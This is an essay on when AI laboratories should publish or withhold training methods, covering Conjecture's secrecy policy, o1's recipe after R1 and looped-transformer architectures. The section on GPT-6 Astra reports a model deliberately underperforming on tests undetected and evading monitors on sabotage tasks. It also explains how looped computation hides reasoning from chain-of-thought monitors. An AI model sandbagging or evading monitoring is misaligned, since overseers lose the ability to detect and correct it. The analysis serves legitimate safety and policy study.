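At Conjecture, a new project that could conceivably make AI more capable is classified as secret at first. To reclassify it as private, everyone on the project must agree, along with the coordinator who oversees all the company's secrets. The coordinator at the time was Connor Leahy, who as a student had decided against releasing his copy of GPT-2. To make a private project public, all its members must agree again, consult trusted outsiders, and get approval from a strong majority of them. The policy names four outside researchers whom the company was considering for this role. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), another published version, has the same approval rules but leaves out the names.

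The lists are short because secrets get harder to keep as more people learn them. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 people do so is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%.

Conjecture's policy gives five examples of presumed hazards. The first three are leaks of code that trains networks faster, of a new technique for doing so, and of a theory that leads to such techniques. The other two concern published techniques. Staff may not let outsiders know that Conjecture has used one to train networks faster, or even that it is interested in doing so.

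Conjecture's reason is that such news draws attention to ideas that do harm on average. This is plausible, because others can learn where to look from a capable laboratory's choice. Under this policy, confirming a method doesn't become safe just because competitors have publicly caught up. If Mark Chen had worked at Conjecture, his post about R1 would probably have counted as a leak.

The rule makes little sense for GRPO, though, now that so many groups have used it successfully.

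Requiring everyone to agree protects well against one person who badly underestimates a risk, but it can also block harmless releases. If each of ten project members has a 90% chance of approving a harmless release, and they decide independently, all ten will approve only 35% of the time. A strong majority might be a better rule for a commercial laboratory that already has reasons not to publish.

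Navaie's public log also conflicts with the rule about confirmation. Competitors would learn what to look for from an entry such as "an architecture that halves training costs." A laboratory could write "a training method" in the log and give the details only to the committee.

### When secrecy still has a purpose

Even after a rival has matched a model's capability, publishing how the model was trained may reveal the laboratory's next method. A paper on last year's algorithm might explain that training became unstable after a certain point, and competitors could guess that the laboratory has since solved that problem. The laboratory can check for this by giving the draft to a few employees who don't know about the newer work and asking them to guess what it is. If they guess correctly, the authors should cut the passages that gave it away.

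Publishing the method may also make the capability cheaper to reach. Suppose a training run costs $30 million with the public method and $10 million with the withheld one. If three outside companies can spend $30 million and ten can spend $10 million, publication raises the number that can afford the run from three to ten.

The third reason is that some harm depends on how many groups use a method, and hardly at all on who used it first. If each group has a 2% chance a year of causing a serious accident, and the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 6% with three groups and 45% with thirty. Once two rivals have caught up, the laboratory has lost its lead, but secrecy can still prevent most of this risk by keeping the method from other groups.

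A laboratory could cite these reasons indefinitely, so each should come with a condition for ending the secrecy. A laboratory protecting a successor can release the old recipe once the successor is public. One protecting a cost advantage can reconsider when someone else publishes an equally cheap method.

### A reasoning recipe after R1

The same five questions apply to most decisions.

1. Which parts of the method are already public?
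2. Who could use the other parts, and how else might they get them?
3. Does any reason for secrecy still apply?
4. What is the least revealing release that would provide most of the benefit?
5. When should the laboratory reconsider?

OpenAI's decision in late 2026 about publishing o1's training methods is one example. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the first results that convinced the company it could scale up this kind of training came in mid-2023, in a project called RLSlow. OpenAI has therefore had more than three years to develop better methods.

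Chen publicly confirmed that OpenAI and DeepSeek had found some of the same core ideas. If those ideas include the reward rule and a similar algorithm, and if OpenAI still uses parts of o1's recipe in its current models, a sensible decision about publishing would differ for each part of the recipe.

| Part of o1's recipe | Public equivalent | Main effect of publishing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
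| Algorithm and reward rule | R1's paper | Independent confirmation for researchers | Publish now |
| Failed methods | Some, from DeepSeek | Fewer wasted runs | Publish those that don't point to current work |
| o1 and its base model compared over many attempts | None from OpenAI | Evidence on whether training adds new abilities | Publish now |
| Checked problems in science and logic | Few | New experiments by academic groups | Publish a sample |
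| Settings and engineering for very large runs | Little | Faster progress by well-funded followers | Withhold, and reconsider in a year |

Publishing the algorithm alone would have a modest benefit, and OpenAI might reasonably decide that writing it up isn't worth the time. The comparison with the base model and the sample of problems would help researchers more.

This decision would change if OpenAI's algorithm turned out to need a third as much computing power as DeepSeek's. Competitors would then not have matched its efficiency, and the algorithm would belong in the same category as the settings for large training runs.

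### An architecture that makes reasoning harder to read

The second decision is about "recurrent depth", a design also called a looped transformer. An ordinary language model passes information through its layers once for each token it writes. A looped model passes information through some of its layers several times before writing each token.

With a layers before the loop, k layers inside it and b layers after it, a model that runs the loop L times puts each token through

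a + kL + b

layers. If a = 20, k = 60, b = 20 and L = 2, each token passes through 160 layers, although the model stores only 100. These numbers are invented and don't describe any OpenAI model.

A looped model saves memory because the second pass uses the same weights as the first. A saving in computing power is less obvious, since every pass takes computation, but a looped model could be smaller or write fewer tokens. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future …*, reports that studies have found savings of 50% to 90% for the same performance.

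The disadvantage is that no one can read what the model computes inside the loop. A chain of thought is useful to safety staff because a long calculation has to pass through written text at regular intervals. With more passes per token, the model can do more of that calculation between one written word and the next.

The Information, a technology publication, reported in early September 2026 that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra. Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited its use of the technique to keep the reasoning legible. According to *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* in Understanding AI, Pachocki put the depth of computation in the company's frontier models "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

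OpenAI's own *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra's monitorability "has decreased" compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When researchers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI notes that these findings come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

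The overview doesn't mention recurrent depth, and the cause of the decline is disputed. Understanding AI cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model. (If the other model succeeded 20% of the time, Astra would succeed about 68% of the time.) The article suggests that looping is part of the reason.

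Raschka (2026) disagrees in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*. He thinks stronger models simply make fewer mistakes and need to write out less reasoning, according to the introduction to a Chinese translation, 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*. The GPT-5.6 model Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, but nobody calls Sol less interpretable for using fewer.

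A later OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), is consistent with both explanations. It found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, and so does making the base model better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can also give a model more control over its chain of thought. Looping may well have contributed to Astra's decline, but models would probably become harder to monitor even without it.

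Suppose OpenAI now had to decide whether to publish the architecture. The decision here depends on three assumptions: that looping did contribute, that more looping would make reasoning even harder to read, and that outsiders couldn't quickly work out OpenAI's large-scale version from existing papers.

The general idea is certainly public. The translation traces it from the Universal Transformer of 2018 to recent work by ByteDance and Google and an open-weight model called Nanbeige4.2-3B. 凤凰网's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes a 2025 Google paper in which k layers looped L times performed almost as well as an ordinary model with k × L layers on many reasoning tasks, and a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, apparently the one Geiping and colleagues published in 2025. OpenAI has not published which layers it loops, how often, how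 it keeps training stable, or how it preserved a readable chain of thought.

Well-funded followers would gain the most from those details. Kahn notes that hiding part of the reasoning can make a model harder to distill. If so, competitors would learn less from Astra's outputs, which would make Astra's training recipe more useful to them.

The strongest reason for secrecy is that the harm grows as more developers adopt the method and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might. Several other experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. Competitors had already learned from the press report that a leading laboratory considered a published technique worth using, a kind of confirmation that Conjecture forbids.

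But saying nothing can also do harm. According to the introduction to the translation, Pachocki wanted to avoid confused reporting setting off a race toward unmonitorable models. A competitor that overestimates how much looping Astra uses may use more than OpenAI did. Kokotajlo also called for an industry standard with careful technical specifications, which would be hard to write without knowing how much looping a model can use before its reasoning becomes unreadable.

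On these assumptions, OpenAI should publish its measurements but withhold the training method. The most useful result would be a comparison of looped and ordinary models of equal ability on the same monitoring tests, along with each model's depth. OpenAI could show the architecture to Apollo, whose assessment already covers whether monitors could detect reasoning behind an attempt to subvert OpenAI's safeguards. If OpenAI knows a training technique that keeps looped models readable, it should publish that too, provided that doing so wouldn't reveal how to make looping work at scale.

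Pachocki promised to share more about the architecture but attached no condition. A good condition would be that the leading laboratories have agreed on a limit for unreadable reasoning. OpenAI should also reconsider if someone else publishes an equivalent large-scale recipe, because secrecy would then protect very little and advice on keeping such models readable would become more urgent. The trend so far is discouraging. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

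Keeping the recipe secret would not resolve a larger dispute. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired around the start of October argue that as long as companies rely on monitorability for safety, they should stop making changes that reduce it. OpenAI denies that it fired them for raising such concerns. If the researchers are right, the most important question is whether OpenAI should use more looping at all.

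### Mistakes and their signs

| Mistake | Typical sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring parity from one benchmark | The case for release relies on a single public score | Run private and longer tests, and ask how the rival trained its model |
| Citing rivals as an excuse | Nobody examined the rival's method until after the decision | Ask what the laboratory would do if the rival were six months behind |
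| Bundling new details with old ones | The summary describes a known method, but the appendix has unpublished settings | Mark every detail as public or new, and decide on the new ones separately |
| Treating an old idea as a finished recipe | All the cited precursors are small models | Ask whether anyone has published the method at the same scale |
| Withholding with no end date | Nobody can say what would change the decision | Write down a date or condition for review |

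It is hard to tell from a single decision whether a laboratory is using a rival's progress as an excuse to publish, because the progress may be real, but it becomes easier over several decisions. A laboratory that mentions its rivals whenever it wants to publish, but keeps other methods secret long after rivals have matched them, is probably deciding on other grounds. Those grounds may be good, such as recruiting researchers or giving staff credit, but then the laboratory should argue for them directly.

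Bundling can easily happen by accident, because authors want a complete paper and reviewers ask for missing settings. Someone who follows the public literature closely should mark up the draft, since the authors may have used a setting for so long that they assume everyone knows it.

### What to measure after release

Before it publishes, a laboratory should write down how much time it expects the paper to save other groups. If it forecasts six months for academic groups and one month for followers, it can later compare those numbers with what happened. It could also ask a trusted outside team to rebuild the method from public material alone and record how long each part takes. Without such a baseline, a quick replication could mean either that the paper helped a lot or that the replicators had almost finished anyway.

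After release, the laboratory can look for answers to a few specific questions.

- How long did the first independent replication take, and what did it cost?
- What kind of group did it, and which base model did the group start from?
- Which of the newly published details did replicators actually use?
- Have outsiders found errors, or run experiments that they couldn't have run before?
- Did other laboratories publish more of their own methods, or less?

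Citations and downloads are easy to count but don't answer these questions. It is better to interview the teams that tried to replicate the method, including those that failed, because a team that gave up may have lacked the part that the laboratory withheld.

For recurrent depth, the measurements should also cover what other developers do. Pachocki and colleagues use two proxies for monitorability that they call imperfect: how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what it writes in one. An outside assessor could still track both in each new generation of models from OpenAI and its competitors, along with how many of those models use looping. If both proxies rose faster in looped models than in ordinary ones of similar ability, that would be a good reason to keep withholding the details OpenAI hasn't yet released.
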